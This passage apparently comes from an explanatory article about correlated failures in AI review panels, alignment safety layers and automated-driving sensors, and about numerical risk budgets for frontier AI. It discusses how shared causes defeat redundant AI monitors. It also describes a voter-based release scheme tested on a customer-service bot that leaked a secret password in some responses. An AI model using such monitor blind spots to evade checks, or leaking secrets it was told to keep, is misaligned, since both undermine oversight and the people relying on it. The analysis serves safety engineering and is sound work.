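The β of 0.46 depends little on the assumed 10% miss rate. With the same correlation, β would be 0.44 for reviewers that miss 1% of faults and 0.53 for reviewers that miss 32%, the judges' average error rate on MNLI. The assumption of a common shock matters much more. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that the same pairwise data fit any shared-cause rate from zero to 4.6%. If the correlation comes from varying difficulty instead, all nine reviewers would miss the same 0.94% of faults, compared with 4.64% under the common-shock model. They also note that the judges were grading text, not auditing other systems, and call the transfer "indicative, not established".

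The comparison is a good reason not to take β from a hardware checklist, though it does not establish that AI panels are ten times worse than safety hardware. Suppose each panel member is wrong on 1% of tasks and a shared cause always leads to the same wrong answer. In the worked budget, shared causes alone would then produce two harmful errors a year if β were 5% and 18 if β were 46%, and adding members would not reduce either number.

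Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how often a second AI reviewer would catch a fault that the first one missed. The last column below applies their catch rates to the worked budget, in which a U of 0.025% means that five wrong answers a year on consequential tasks reach the later check.

| What the two reviewers share | Assumed β | Missed faults caught | Harmful errors a year |
|---|---|---|---|
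| Model family, tools and hosting | 0.90 | 10% | 4.5 |
| Tools or hosting, but not the model version | 0.70 | 29% | 3.6 |
| At most a cloud provider | 0.46 | 51% | 2.5 |
| No AI component, with a rule-based check added | 0.05 | 86% | 0.7 |

A reviewer that misses 10% of faults independently would catch 90% of them. Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the β values of 0.90 and 0.70 without measuring them and took 0.05 from the top of the IEC range, so the table shows only the direction of the effect, not its size. The last row also assumes that the mixed system's misses are less correlated even on faults that the rule-based check cannot settle. Without that assumption, its catch rate on those faults falls back to 51%.

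### Layers of AI safety

The same arithmetic applies to the methods that developers use to make an AI system safe. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider defense in depth, which means stacking several protections so that one can fail without causing harm. If ten layers each fail with probability 0.1, the probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but still 0.1 if they always fail together.

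Even a small departure from independence invalidates the first figure. With a β of 1%, a shared cause would defeat all ten layers one time in 1,000, ten million times as often as if the layers failed independently.

Dung and Mai compare seven alignment techniques, including training on human feedback, debate between AI systems and direct changes to a model's internal representations. They ask which of seven general conditions could make each technique fail. These conditions include a sudden jump in AI capabilities and developers' unwillingness to accept the "safety tax", the added expense or loss of performance that a safe system requires. They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many, but not all, of these weaknesses. Their analysis is theoretical, so it gives no value for β.

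They also argue that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique that fails under different conditions. Suppose an existing layer fails 10% of the time. Adding a second layer that fails 1% of the time, but only when the first one does, gives a joint failure rate of 1%. Adding one that fails 5% of the time, independently of the first, gives 0.5%.

### Common causes in automated driving

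Car makers must apply similar reasoning before regulators approve an automated vehicle. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the process behind a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. The system's injury rate must be below that of human drivers by a chosen safety factor. In an illustrative example, human drivers cause 150 severe or fatal injuries per billion hours.

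The engineers divide this allowance among hazardous scenarios, such as a slower car suddenly entering the lane. For each one they calculate

injury rate = rate of the scenario × P(wrong reaction) × P(collision) × P(injury)

This has the same form and weakness as the worked budget. Werling and colleagues warn that the product can be inaccurate when several of the probabilities depend on a common variable. They recommend using cautious estimates, building a more detailed model, or splitting the scenario into narrower ones. For a panel, splitting the scenario means giving easy and hard tasks separate rates.

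The problem recurs with redundant sensors. In another illustrative example, a car brakes if at least two of three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, one sensor never misses the pedestrian, another misses once and the third misses twice. In a first analysis, Werling and colleagues assume that the sensors fail independently, because camera, lidar and radar work on different principles. They obtain a failure probability of about 1 in 90,000 for the whole system. Reaching the same estimate by testing the whole system would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure, a hundred times as many.

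That saving depends on the sensors failing independently. If something hides the pedestrian from all three sensors in one encounter in 10,000, the system fails about ten times as often as the estimate predicts, but a sample of 1,000 encounters has a 90% chance of containing no such case. The framework therefore includes a separate analysis of dependent performance. Engineers then simulate the car and its surroundings together, so that conditions such as weather can affect several components at once.

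Designers can also remove a risk by narrowing what the system does. The example system does not operate in rain or at construction sites. An operator could likewise keep a class of hard tasks away from a panel, though the people who do those tasks would then need their own risk budget.

### The dispute over numerical budgets

Developers of the most capable AI systems seldom set such budgets. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that aviation has numerical criteria, such as one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours, while frontier AI mostly uses capability thresholds instead. A capability threshold specifies what a model must be able to do before its developer adds safeguards, but not how much harm is acceptable.

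*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) criticizes phrases such as "meaningful uplift" in biological weapon creation, because without numbers nobody can enforce them consistently. One developer rated in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The developer scored 10% for quantitative risk tolerance because it had not stated what probability of such harm it would accept.

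Werling and colleagues argue that even approximate numbers often lead to more consistent decisions than purely qualitative analysis, and that they turn an unacceptable risk into a specific requirement. The worked budget shows that 3,000 tests are not enough, and it identifies the reviewer's catch rate as an assumption that someone has to test. An operator told only that "the panel is highly accurate and a reviewer checks its output" could not decide whether 3,000 tests are enough.

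The objection is that a precise result can hide how little evidence supports it. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (2026), Watts and Sokol had copies of a model vote on whether to release a response, and generated a new one if too few approved. In one task, a customer service bot had to keep a password secret, and 11 of 50 sampled responses revealed it. Watts and Sokol estimated the failure rate for different numbers of voters in two ways. One method treated all bad responses as equally likely to be approved, while the other gave each sampled response its own approval rate.

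They then tested six voters, releasing a response only if at least four approved it. Of 1,000 released responses, 3.2% revealed the password, while the two methods had predicted 2.2% and 4.2%. Both methods were therefore reasonably accurate at that failure rate. But when Watts and Sokol used them to estimate the cost of reducing failures to one in a trillion, the first gave 41 times the cost of an unchecked response and the second gave 160 times.

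Eleven bad responses are too few to support such an extrapolation. A type that makes up 24% of all bad responses would have a 5% chance of being absent from a sample of that size. If all the voters always approved the same 1% of bad responses, adding voters could not bring the failure rate below about 0.3%. Watts and Sokol's proof requires that some safe response win more approval than any unsafe one, and they acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this.

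Both frameworks from conventional engineering also leave some faults unquantified. IEC excludes software faults from its β, and Werling and colleagues point out that engineers have no broadly accepted statistical method for validating software reliability. Engineers instead handle programming faults with development standards, which become stricter as the tolerated failure rate falls.

An operator can reduce false precision by giving each input as a range. Suppose that between 5% and 20% of tasks are consequential, the later check misses between 10% and 50% of errors, and U is between 0.01% and 0.1%. The number of harmful errors is then between 0.1 and 20 a year, which is too wide a range to show whether the panel meets a tolerance of one. Better evidence about U would help most, because U contributes a factor of ten to the uncertainty, compared with five for the check and four for the share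 of consequential tasks.

Numerical budgets work best for errors that an operator can count. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes setting thresholds for AI misuse by expected harm. The method is to build scenarios, separate the additional harm that AI makes possible from the harm that would occur without it, and use indicators such as benchmark scores to estimate the inputs. For biological weapons, however, the paper finds too little evidence to support a numerical threshold.
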